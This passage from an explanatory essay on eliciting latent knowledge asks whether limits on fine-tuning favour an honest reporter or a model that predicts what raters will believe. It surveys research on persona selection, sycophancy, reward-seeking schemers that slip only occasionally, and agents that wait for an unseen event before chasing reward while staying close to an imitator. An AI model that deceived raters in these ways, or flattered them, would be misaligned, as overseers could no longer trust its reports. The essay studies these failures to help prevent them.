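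*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, is a recent statement of the selection view. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper credits the idea to earlier writers. In the strictest form of the view, fine-tuning is conditioning, meaning that each training example is evidence about what sort of character is speaking, and characters who would have given that answer become more probable.

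A few true labels could shift a model strongly towards imitating a careful expert. Suppose one in twenty of the speakers it can imitate is such an expert, and that on questions with a popular wrong answer the expert gives the true one 90% of the time and everyone else 30% of the time. Each true label on such a question triples the odds in favour of the expert. Ten labels multiply them by 3^10, or about 59,000, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into roughly 3,100 to 1. But labels can only separate speakers who would answer the training questions differently.

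Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse personas because simulating people is already a flexible way to pursue goals, and because developers train assistants to behave in ways that a helpful, knowledgeable person could. They compare this to how evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into different limbs. Their evidence includes models that were trained to write insecure code and then expressed a wish to harm people. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer has this effect, presumably because writing it no longer suggests a malicious author.

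However, they think the strict version is too strong. In one test, they described two tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one it tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and had it complete a user message announcing which task a coin flip had chosen. It tended to write that the coin had chosen the preferred task, while its pretrained version gave both outcomes about even odds. A model that had only learned which character to play in its own replies should not do this, though the character's traits may have leaked into other text. They also cite conflicting results on whether fine-tuning teaches new abilities. Models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They expect much longer post-training to leave more room for new mechanisms to develop, although they did not notice their account becoming less useful during 2025,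 when post-training grew substantially.

Even if fine-tuning merely selects among behaviours the model already has, it will select honesty only if the model represents the truth in a form close to language, an honest speaker is easy to pick out, and the labels contain few systematic errors.

### Truth in a form close to language

A model may know something in a form that has no short translation into words, in which case "answer as well as you can" is no longer a short addition. Christiano and colleagues imagine a model that makes long-term predictions using principles of sociology so alien that they don't involve what any individual believes or wants. They also note that researchers looking inside language models recognise some of the computations but not many others.

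Optimists reply that this counterexample will not come up in practice. The reply is more convincing for a language model than for the SmartVault's predictor, which learns from camera footage and may never need a word for "diamond". A language model learns from text that people wrote using human concepts, so many of its facts should already be tied to words. Fine-tuning also seems to leave most of this vocabulary unchanged. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders fitted to a pretrained model, which split its activity into separate features, usually still work after post-training. One study they cite found that less than 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. They caution that the features researchers can interpret may be more likely than others to carry over.

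Optimists can also point out that ARC only needs an honest reporter to answer plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter doesn't have to explain alien sociology. But even a plain question can need a long translation if the model works out the answer in unfamiliar terms. This problem seems unlikely to matter much for facts that people have often written about. It could matter more if developers train models on genomic data or readings from industrial sensors, where Marks and colleagues think personas might also no longer fit easily.

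### Picking out the honest speaker

The best evidence that honesty is easy to select comes from Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They suggest that a model learns to represent "truthful speaker" as a type because reliable sources share a style and agree on facts. To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, a small assistant, on true answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used low-rank adapters, so the training made only a limited change to the model.

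On test questions about unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% when graded by an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% when graded by the researchers. Training on false answers reduced the automatic score to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions does not explain the effect. A fifth of the data worked about as well as four fifths, which fits the idea that the examples identify a speaker rather than teach individual facts. On a separate set of misconceptions, however, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may also come from learning to answer "no", which is often right because many of its questions contain a false assumption.

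A second experiment used a tiny language model trained on arithmetic from four invented sources. In one version, two sources were mostly right about every operation and the other two were mostly wrong. A simple probe of the model's internal state could predict whether its next answer would be right, even for operations the probe had not been trained on. When each source was right about a different set of operations, this was harder to predict. So a general notion of truth seems to depend on sources that are reliable across many subjects.

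Every reliable source in ordinary pretraining text has human limits, which is a problem for ELK. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field believe. A model that simulates experts would therefore pass their tests as easily as one that reports everything it knows. They also did not compare the adapters with less restricted training, so the results don't show that limiting change helped.

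A model can withhold what it knows by imitating a sincere speaker who doesn't know it. Marks and colleagues describe a model that can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play an Alice who lies. Or it might switch to Bob for those questions, in which case neither character is lying, because Bob doesn't know the answers.

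A defender of the optimistic view can reply that switching to Bob requires an extra rule about when to switch, and that a limit on change discourages extra rules, just as it discourages the banana rule. This reply works for the Olympics example, because other questions about recent events show that Alice is the usual speaker. It works less well for the vault. The model can get every training question right without a switching rule by always playing a sincere guard who watches the footage and believes it. Better labels would rule out only the guards who know less than the labellers.

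### Wrong labels

Labellers share misconceptions and fall for the same tricks, so their mistakes are not random. Suppose an honest reporter has the 30-bit lead from the earlier example and gives each wrong label a probability of 1 in 100, while a human simulator predicts these labels almost perfectly. Each wrong label then reduces the honest reporter's lead by log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so five wrong labels are enough to eliminate it.

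In an ideal code, the losses on all labels add up, so five mistakes are too many whether the dataset has a thousand labels or a million. But developers usually average the loss, and with a fixed penalty, the share of wrong labels then matters rather than their number. With early stopping, the number can matter again if a developer uses each label once, because a larger dataset then means more training steps, and the pull towards the starting model weakens as the run gets longer.

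Christiano and colleagues proposed several ways to keep such errors rare:

- Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, which leaves doubtful cases out.
- An AI critic could point out how a labeller might have been fooled.
- If a handful of labels had an unusually large influence on the reporter, developers could check them again or throw them out.

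Learning from fewer labels would also help, since there would be fewer chances for error. But Christiano and colleagues warned against getting this efficiency by letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor, because sharing might itself favour imitating people. This concern applies to an assistant, where the reporter and predictor share all their parameters.

The persona account adds that some false labels do more harm than others. If a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential, Marks and colleagues would train it to say that it cannot reveal them, not that it has none, because the false denial is evidence that the Assistant is willing to lie. By the same reasoning, a labeller's honest mistake should do little to make the Assistant a liar, but it is still evidence about how much the Assistant knows. A labeller who sincerely says an empty vault is safe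 gives the same answer as the trusting guard, so training on that answer makes the guard persona more likely.

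## The view that small changes favour predicting human answers

People who think small changes favour predicting human answers believe that pretraining has already built a procedure for predicting what raters will accept, whereas the optimistic view assumes that fine-tuning would have to build it. A model that forecasts human text well must predict what people write when they are misinformed, have seen only part of the evidence, or have been deceived. According to *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), which trains models to predict what a person will say next, a model that does this well must implicitly reason about the speaker's intent and beliefs. Fine-tuning then only has to apply that ability to the raters' questions, which may be a smaller change than learning to answer honestly.

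OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) warned that a model trained on human labels might simply repeat its supervisors' errors, and that the paper's own experiments could make this problem look easier than it is. In those experiments, strong models fine-tuned on labels from weaker models often outperformed the weaker models. But pretraining had not taught the strong models to imitate weak ones, and the largest may even have found such imitation harder. By contrast, future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think and say.

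### Reusing the predictor's model of people

Christiano put numbers on the argument in 2021. He imagined a model that watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Both reporters need the same model of the world, which he supposed takes N bits, with N around a trillion. The human simulator then only has to find the part of that world model that predicts what a person will enter as the answer, and he allowed 1,000 bits for this. The direct translator needs rules that connect the model's internal concepts to words, and he allowed 10,000 bits for those. The totals are

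human simulator: N + 1,000 bits

direct translator: N + 10,000 bits

Under the 2^−k prior used earlier, N cancels and the prior favours the human simulator by a factor of 2^9,000. If the model predicts that someone will blackmail Alice, but the people who supply the answers would never notice, the human simulator leaves the blackmail out of its answer.

Christiano chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them. They fit an assistant, though, because fine-tuning starts with the N bits already in place, leaving conditional description lengths of only 1,000 and 10,000 bits. Under ARC's complexity penalty, a human simulator had to contain its own model of how people think, so the direct translator had a chance if the predictor was not too large. A simulator that can reuse the predictor's model of people no longer has that disadvantage.

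The direct translator can reuse that model too. The people in it speak a language, so the model must already contain a lot of information about what words mean. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the problem with Christiano, found it very plausible that the translator could save enough bits this way to be as simple as a human simulator, but he described two situations in which it could not. If the model represents people as networks of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract what their words mean. If it represents their reasoning at a higher level, it has to include their biases and mistakes, and the simplest way to reuse their language also copies the mistakes, which produces a human simulator again.

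Copied mistakes seem the more likely problem in a language model. The model learns the word "safe" from people who sometimes call dangerous things safe, so to use the word honestly it must separate the meaning from those people's beliefs. The arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues suggests that models can partly do this, though not necessarily for facts that nobody knows.

### Making honest answers pay for themselves

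Christiano thought the direct translator was at a disadvantage because it specifies language twice, once in the world model's people and once in the translation rules. He proposed to specify language first and then use it to infer much of how people behave. The model would have two output heads on top of a shared world model, one for each reporter, and learning would have two stages:

1. Choose both heads and half of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
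2. Choose the rest of the world model, including the people, and keep only versions in which the two heads agree on the training questions.

The agreement condition saves bits in stage 2. Most of the populations that the world model could contain would use words differently from the honest head. If only one in 2^10,000 would use them correctly, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

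(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This is exactly the length of the human simulator on its own, so the condition saves as many bits as the honest head adds. Christiano expected it to save no more than that, because one head can always be made to agree with the other by copying it.

Christiano planned to break the tie with better labels. A single person would answer most questions, and some of their mistakes would be corrected by a more careful process that used extra footage, several people and help from AI systems. A simulator of the single person would no longer fit the labels. A simulator of the careful process would still fit them, so he had to assume that this simulator is more complex, at 2,000 bits instead of 1,000. With some further assumptions, the honest model then has a 1,000-bit advantage. He thought the specifics were unlikely to hold up.

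Hubinger found several ways for a human simulator to exploit the two-stage procedure. The agreement condition is in effect a free test of the second half of the world model, and a simulator can substitute another test:

- **Predicting the training data.** The simulator could require the world model to predict one part of each training input from the rest, which may save an enormous number of bits. An honest model could add the same test, but a world model that passes it probably already gets human language right, so requiring the heads to agree would save little more.
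- **People who understand nothing.** One can block that trick by requiring agreement on all possible inputs instead of the training data. But then the condition needs an exception for questions people can't understand, where an honest answer should differ from theirs. A world model whose people have "rocks for brains" meets the condition trivially, because the exception covers every question.
- **People who avoid complications.** The world model could contain people who never choose to live for a million years, for example, and then it doesn't have to specify what they would say at that age.

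Hubinger thought the data-prediction trick was probably fatal to Christiano's original version, and that the case of people who understand nothing was basically fatal to the modified one. The arithmetic also assumes that splitting the world model between two stages adds no bits, which he thought might be false for real networks.

The method is also hard to apply to assistants. It saves bits only if the model of people is still incomplete when the honest head is chosen, but pretraining completes that model before fine-tuning begins, so agreement with an honest head then saves few bits. To use the idea, a developer would have to change pretraining, which neither a KL penalty nor early stopping does.

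### The same bias under a KL penalty

A KL penalty ignores how a model arrives at its answers, but it can favour human answers for a simpler reason. Suppose that the reference model gives the answer a person would expect with probability 0.30 and the true answer with probability 0.02. If raters can't tell which is right, both earn the same reward. From the formula for the optimum, the fine-tuned model keeps the reference model's odds:

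0.30 / 0.02 = 15

These odds are 15 to 1 at every value of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same property to explain why fine-tuned models lose variety in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Lowering β does not make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one that earns the same reward.

Training can still make an assistant give the expected answer much more often, even when that answer is a popular mistake and no rater preferred it to the truth. If all the other answers receive far less reward and disappear, the expected answer rises from 30% to about 94%, and the true answer from 2% to about 6%.

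For the true answer to draw level, it needs an extra reward of

β × ln 15 ≈ 2.7β

With β at 0.1, raters need to give the true answer only about 0.27 more reward to offset odds of 15 to 1 in favour of the expected answer. But if they instead give the expected answer 0.1 more reward, its odds rise from 15 to 1 to about 41 to 1.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding enough reward to high-scoring answers that are rare under the reference model to offset their rarity. In this example, this would make the two answers equally likely. The method cannot favour the true answer, because it treats all high-scoring answers as equally good.

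A stronger penalty can outweigh a clear preference for the truth. Suppose β is 1 and the reward model predicts that people prefer the true answer in four out of five comparisons. The odds still favour the expected answer by 15 to 4, so the model gives it 79% of the time when it gives one of the two. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that this bias remains if developers replace the KL divergence with other measures from the same broad family.

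In the paper's experiments with two language models, the reference model nearly always gave one of two sampled responses a far higher probability than the other, possibly because the probability of a text shrinks with its length. Odds of 15 to 1 between two particular texts are therefore mild. For honesty, though, the relevant comparison is between the total probabilities of all the ways to word each answer, and these may be much closer.

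Changing the reference model during training doesn't remove the bias either. Some developers periodically reset it to the current model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the optimum after k such rounds is the same as with the original reference model and a penalty of β/k, so the odds between equally rewarded answers are still 15 to 1. In the paper's experiments, however, resets reached a higher true reward than a lower β did, so the theoretical optimum does not fully describe their effect.

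This bias could be most severe for the answers ELK is about. If no person could know that the diamond is gone, a model of human text may give that answer a probability of only one in a million. To become as likely as an expected answer with probability 0.30, it would need 12.6β more reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the reference model never gives a successful answer, the best policy is the reference model itself. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, and the model may never produce one this rare.

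### Staying close to an imitator

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a KL penalty at least keeps a model close to how people behave. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) doubt this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The reference model only imitates people, and a model can stay close to it while doing things that no person would do.

Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and an imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is about 0.01 nats. If a fine-tuned model copies the imitator exactly, the divergence from the model to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the model to the person is infinite. Training the imitator makes the person-to-imitator divergence small, and the KL penalty limits the model-to-imitator divergence. Neither limits the model-to-person divergence, which is the one a developer would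 care about.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives shorter hypotheses more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant in which people behave the same way until some event E happens, and then do whatever earns a nearly maximal reward. The variant is longer by Δ bits, which mostly describe the event and the reward. If E has never happened, the hypothesis and its variant have predicted all past behaviour equally well, so the variant keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.

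An agent can therefore wait for E and then pursue reward for any length of time, while its total divergence from the imitator stays at roughly Δ bits. If Δ were 25 bits, the divergence would be about 17 nats. More training data barely helps. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex as the data grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

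They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, an agent wrote the teacher's lines and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. They set a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the agent's divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation, instead of using a penalty.

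With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because Mixtral itself predicts more silence once a conversation consists of it. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour but could not always keep it up. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and judged the original Mixtral's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

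A limit of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the model of people does as rarely as once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly ignore a student even that often, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the model of people. When they made the conversations longer but kept the same total limit, silence was about as common as before with 10 nats and more common with 20, so a low divergence per token can be misleading.

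They acknowledge that the theorem assumes an unrealistic learning algorithm and that the experiment confirms only parts of the argument. The theorem requires a behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, but silence in the experiment was simple for other reasons. Neither result directly concerns honest answering. But if the reward comes from raters, "say whatever they will approve of" is a simple policy with a high reward, and the theorem suggests that a KL penalty might do little to prevent it. A switch to honest reporting might require just as little divergence, but the reward does not encourage it where raters are mistaken.

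Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a policy within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the trusted person. Nobody knows how to build a practical version. The imitator would also make the problem of latent knowledge worse, because a trusted person who sees only the camera footage says that the diamond is safe, and keeping a model closer to that person makes it harder for the model to give any other answer.

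### How much depends on reuse

Whether fine-tuning can redirect a model of people with only a small change also depends on how good that model is. Today's assistants are poor at imitating people when simply asked to. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compared models with 50 human participants and found no evidence that frontier models such as GPT-5.4 simulated human memory better than less advanced ones. When asked how students would do after reading a document, frontier models predicted that they would answer every question. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B were not much better at writing like human users than the far smaller Qwen3-8B, and their messages tended to be long, hedged and recognisable as an assistant's.

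These results count against the idea that a few words are enough to turn an assistant into an accurate human simulator. They are weaker evidence about fine-tuning. Turing-reward training made Qwen3-8B more humanlike than the much larger models, but the ability could have been there already or training could have added it. Also, a reporter only has to predict which answer a rater will believe, which may be much easier than imitating how a student forgets or how a Reddit user writes.

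By December 2021, Christiano no longer treated reuse as the central difficulty. In an appendix on weight sharing, Christiano and colleagues agreed that a reporter trained jointly with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse its model of people. But even if a developer prevented this, the reporter could learn a human simulator from scratch, and that simulator would be simpler than a direct translator if the predictor is complex enough. A method that prevents a simulator built from scratch must therefore rely on something other than simplicity, and they expected it to work about as well against one that reuses the predictor. They also preferred the counterexample without reuse because it applies even when the predictor has no model of people.

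They also did not expect weight sharing to help honesty. They argued that a human simulator accounts for the human part of the predictor just as well as a direct translator does, so sharing would amount to "treading water". This was their answer to the hope that a predictor which has to represent people can't be simple enough to make the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors fail.

ARC's reasoning fits its aim of finding a method that works in every case. Reusing what pretraining learned about people matters more for an assistant. If fine-tuning had to build a model of human judgement from scratch, a limit on change might well make the human simulator harder to learn, even where it is simpler than a direct translator. Because fine-tuning can reuse that knowledge, the same limit may have little effect on the simulator and still make a long translation harder to learn.

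### When the reference model is already an assistant

The odds of 15 to 1 came from a reference model that predicts human text, but developers often use a different one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual choice as a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on examples of good answers. If this earlier training raised the probability of the true answer to 0.40 and lowered that of the popular mistake to 0.10, the KL penalty would preserve odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the truth, and reinforcement learning that rewarded both answers equally could not make the mistake the more likely answer again.

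This reply works if the earlier training made the model honest. But that training also started from the pretrained model, usually with no KL penalty and for a limited number of steps. Its examples came from people or from models that people had checked. So on questions that no expert can check, the new reference model is honest only if honesty has already generalised beyond those examples.

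## The view that these constraints cannot see the difference

Optimists and pessimists disagree about which reporter lies closer to the pretrained model, but both assume that a limit on change favours the closer one. On a third view, the most popular limit, a KL penalty, often favours neither. It depends only on the text a model produces, and an honest reporter and a human simulator can produce the same text on the training questions.

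For the same reason, Christiano and colleagues concluded that using information beyond behaviour "seems necessary". Their argument was about separate reporters, but it applies almost unchanged to assistants.

### Same outputs, same penalty

*Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* defines two classifiers C₁ and C₂ as behaviourally identical on an input distribution D if C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x from D. In the ELK case, the classifiers are an honest reporter and a human simulator, and D contains only statements that people can judge reliably.

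A language model assigns probabilities to answers, so the condition has to be π₁(y|x) = π₂(y|x) for every training prompt x and every answer y. The expected reward and the KL penalty depend on the model only through these probabilities, so replacing π₁ with π₂ changes neither, for any β and any reference model. Suppose the reference model answers "stolen" half the time about an obvious theft, and fine-tuning raises this to 95%. The divergence on that question is about 0.49 nats, whether the new model looks up the diamond's position or works out what a guard would conclude.

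The result also holds for long conversations. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the penalty as an average over the states that the model's own actions lead to. Two models with the same output probabilities reach the same states equally often, so they receive the same penalty.

But the condition requires more than the same final answers. Many assistants write out their reasoning before answering, and a KL penalty over the whole text includes that reasoning. A simulator that wrote "a rater would believe this footage" would receive a different penalty from an honest reporter. The argument applies only if the written reasoning also matches, or if the model reasons about the rater without writing it down.

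A similar argument applies to motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes an AI that wants reward, another that wants long-term power, and a third with a patchwork of habits tuned to its training tasks. All three can behave identically in training but very differently in deployment.

### Penalties on behaviour and penalties on mechanism

A penalty on behaviour depends only on inputs and outputs, while a penalty on mechanism also depends on something inside the model, such as its weights, its activations or the length of its computation. A fine-tuned model's internals contain information that a KL penalty ignores. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that simple tools can reveal what kind of text a developer fine-tuned a model on, just from how its activations changed.

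Such information can sometimes distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike. *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* reports an experiment with Pythia-70M, a small language model. Researchers trained a classifier to recognise professions, using data in which profession and gender always matched. The classifier mostly learned gender. On balanced data, it was 87% accurate for gender and 62% for profession.

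The researchers then found the 67 internal features that contributed most to its answers, judged that 55 concerned gender, and switched those off. Accuracy for profession rose to 89%, and to 93% after they retrained the last layer on the same ambiguous data. The final accuracy matched that of a classifier trained on balanced data. They needed examples that broke the link between gender and profession only to check the result.

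*Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* predicts that this method will fail on ELK. The researchers could recognise a gender feature from the words that activated it. But a feature for "true according to smart humans" would respond to the same easy statements as a feature for "true", so someone would still have to work out which was which. A penalty on mechanism has the same problem. It can treat the two reporters differently, but that helps only if it happens to penalise the honest one less.

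### Measuring KL on questions nobody can label

The identical-outputs argument applies only to prompts where the developer measures the penalty. Computing a KL divergence requires two models and a prompt but no labels, so a developer could also measure it on hard questions where the two reporters disagree. Some experiments already add a KL term on prompts from outside the training domain.

Suppose the reference model answers one of these questions with "safe" 90% of the time and "stolen" 10% of the time, and the diamond is in fact gone. A model that always answers "stolen" has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, on this question, while one that always answers "safe" has a divergence of 0.1. Adding this question therefore favours the human simulator. If the reference model answered "stolen" 60% of the time, the divergences would be 0.5 for "stolen" and 0.9 for "safe", and adding the question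 would favour honesty.

Nobody can reward the right answer to such a question, so the penalty can at best preserve the reference model's answers, whether they are honest or merely what people would expect. If the reference is a raw pretrained model, it is unclear what "its answer" means, because the model continues text, and the continuation depends on what sort of document the question seems to come from.

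The developer also has to find suitable questions. *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* distinguishes a "relaxed" version of its problem, where one has unlabelled inputs on which the classifiers disagree, from a "hard" version without such inputs. It describes progress on the hard version as preferable, because many such inputs may not be available in practice. In the vault example, people can only write scenes with tricks they already know about, and the worrying scenes involve unfamiliar ones.

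### Rare questions in an average

Even when the hard questions are among the prompts, they may have little effect on the average. Imagine that fine-tuning raises an answer's probability from 0.01 to 1 on one prompt in 10,000 and changes nothing else. The divergence on that prompt is ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Averaged over all prompts, it is

4.6 / 10,000 ≈ 0.0005 nats

With β at 0.1, this reduces the objective by about 0.00005. A developer watching the average KL during training would not notice it, and a batch of 512 random prompts would have a 5% chance of including the affected one.

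A KL penalty still trades reward against divergence on a rare prompt as it does on any other, because both count only one time in 10,000. The problem arises when a change affects common and rare prompts together. If a new way of answering earns 0.001 more reward on average across the common prompts and also changes the answer on the rare one, the gain is about twenty times the penalty for the rare change, so the rare prompt has almost no effect on whether training favors the new way of answering. A fixed cap on average divergence has a further weakness, since a model can use all the permitted divergence on a few prompts. The main result of *Catastrophic Goodhart* concerns a related failure, in which a KL penalty does not protect against occasional enormous errors in the reward itself.

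One could take the largest divergence instead of the average. Cohen and colleagues do something like this in their theorem on imitators, taking the maximum over everything the agent might observe. The rare change above would then count for its full 4.6 nats. But nobody can search all possible prompts for the largest divergence, and the theorem shows that even this stricter limit leaves an agent much freedom in situations that have never come up before. A different measure of output would not obviously help either. Cohen and colleagues considered total variation distance, which is based on differences in probability rather than ratios, and found that it would give bad results even if the imitator copied people perfectly.

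### When the outputs nearly match

One objection is that no training run fits its data perfectly. Real networks never have exactly equal probabilities, so a KL penalty will always differ slightly between an honest reporter and a human simulator, and that difference might matter over a long run.

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, one reporter does so 95% of the time, and another 97%. The reporters' KL divergences from the reference model are about 0.017 and 0.037 nats, so with β at 0.1, the penalty on the more accurate reporter is larger by 0.002. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, that reporter's expected reward is higher by 0.02, ten times as much. A small difference in outputs can therefore determine which reporter training favours, but here it does so through the reward, while the penalty pushes weakly towards the reporter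 that has changed less.

Geodesic's post *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* notes that a model which only pretends to cooperate will sometimes slip, so training might gradually favour a sincere motive, even one that was much rarer at the start. This argument works for a schemer that occasionally defects, but not for a human simulator, which predicts the labels, including the wrong ones. Any remaining differences in fit may well favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought that with a billion labels a developer might need an error rate as low as one in a billion. They considered this potentially achievable with enough care, but expensive if every label needs it.

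### The weights and the path of training

The identical-outputs argument does not cover weight-distance penalties, weight decay or early stopping. Two networks that produce the same text usually have different weights, so a weight-distance penalty will usually favour one of them. Both sides' arguments about description length therefore apply to these constraints and to how gradient descent moves through the weights, but not to a KL penalty itself.

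Networks can also have different weights without any meaningful difference in mechanism, as when two neurons swap places. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) followed three networks with different random starting weights. Their weights started far apart and moved further apart, even though their outputs started roughly the same and changed in similar ways. The problem should be milder in fine-tuning, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights and is unlikely to rearrange them extensively.

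A second objection is that gradient descent from the pretrained weights may reach one reporter more easily than the other, even where a KL penalty is the same for both. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) shows that the training path can affect the result. It compares fine-tuning a whole network with linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only a final layer. In a simplified linear setting with good pretrained features, fine-tuning distorted those features and did worse than linear probing on data very unlike the training data, although it did better on familiar data. The result is about accuracy, but it shows that a low training loss does not determine how a model behaves on other data.

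For reinforcement learning, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a model that is a mixture of fixed policies, where training changes only each policy's share. They proved that under exact gradient ascent, policies with less than the highest reward die out. Among policies tied for the highest reward, those with a larger share at the start keep gaining on the others. If a and b are two tied policies with shares w_a and w_b, then

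d/dt log(w_a/w_b) = (w_a − w_b)(r* − r̄)

where r* is the reward they both earn and r̄ is the current average reward. The larger share gets larger updates because the model samples that policy more often.

This effect can be strong. Suppose a model starts by answering honestly 6% of the time, simulating its raters 4% of the time and failing otherwise, and that either successful method earns 1 and failure earns 0. The odds of honesty over simulation start at 1.5 to 1. Solving the equations gives odds of about 4.4 to 1 when 90% of answers succeed, and about 12 to 1 at 99%. If the starting shares are swapped, the same odds favour simulation.

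A KL penalty does not change these odds if honesty and simulation produce the same text. The penalty then depends only on their combined share, so it can slow training or halt it at 90%, but the odds at 90% are still 4.4 to 1. Because honesty and simulation are here two ways of producing one text, this case differs from that of two different texts with equal rewards, where the penalty's optimum keeps the reference model's odds.

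Someone who holds the third view can accept all of this, because the preference comes from the starting model and the learning rule and would exist without any penalty. That seems right about KL, but less so about early stopping. Geodesic simulated a model whose honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks and whose cheating always works. If cheating was rare enough initially, the model learned honest work first and switched to cheating only after much more training. Similarly, if wrong labels make a human simulator score slightly better than an honest reporter, stopping early might preserve the honest reporter, provided that honesty was more common at the start.

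So far, the evidence from real language models comes from artificial setups. Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly if the prompt had label A and refused if it had label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on prompts with label A then made the model answer as Alice almost every time. On the same questions, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with label A and fell from 40% to zero with label B. In a version with six labels, the model could learn to answer under the three labels it trained on and refuse under the other three.

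These experiments show that training can select a whole policy, including behaviour it never tested. But the researchers had built the policies in beforehand, and Alice and Bob were not tied, since Bob earned nothing on A. Geodesic says that its toy models do not prove that the same effects occur in language models.

### What the view predicts

A developer could compare these views by fine-tuning many copies of one pretrained model with different values of β and keeping only those that end with nearly the same outputs on the training prompts. The developer would then ask them questions whose answers the developer knows but raters would get wrong. Copies trained with a stronger penalty should be more honest if small changes favour honesty, and less honest if small changes favour predicting people. On the third view, honesty should show no consistent trend with β. The answers should depend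 on the starting model, the data and perhaps chance, and should change if the developer limits changes in the weights instead of changes in the outputs.

Variation between otherwise similar runs would fit this view, and it occurs elsewhere in machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how developers usually choose a model for its low error on the training distribution, then check it on new examples from the same distribution. They learn little from either step about how the model handles other inputs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) cites an empirical study in which models that differed in their random seeds did about equally well on familiar data but very differently on unfamiliar data. In Geodesic's simulations, too, runs from an even starting mix ended with different winners, especially with small batches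 and a high learning rate.

A more recent result suggests that chance may matter less in fine-tuning language models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. They tried different learning schedules, hoping to find solutions that fitted the training data equally well but were better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They could also predict a model's alignment scores on particular questions from its activations before the narrow fine-tuning. They did not measure honesty or compare KL penalties, but their results suggest that proponents of the third view should put more weight on the starting model than on luck.

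## Evidence on which behaviour lies closer to the pretrained model

Nobody has measured the description length of either reporter, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have looked at what pretrained models do before fine-tuning, and at which behaviour fine-tuning produces when the labels fit both behaviours or contain predictable mistakes. Almost all of these experiments use questions that people can already answer, because otherwise researchers could not tell an honest answer from the answer a human would give. Few vary the strength of a limit on how much the model changes, so they are better evidence of which behaviour is closer than of what a penalty would do.

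### Agreeing with the user before fine-tuning

If predicting people is the closer behaviour, a raw pretrained model might already adapt its answers to the person asking. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that this happens. In their test, a user states their name, job and an opinion, then asks whether the assistant agrees with a claim on the same subject. Large models strongly favoured the answer that matched the user's view. This tendency, called sycophancy, increased steeply with model size. It hardly changed with the amount of reinforcement learning, and appeared even in models trained without any.

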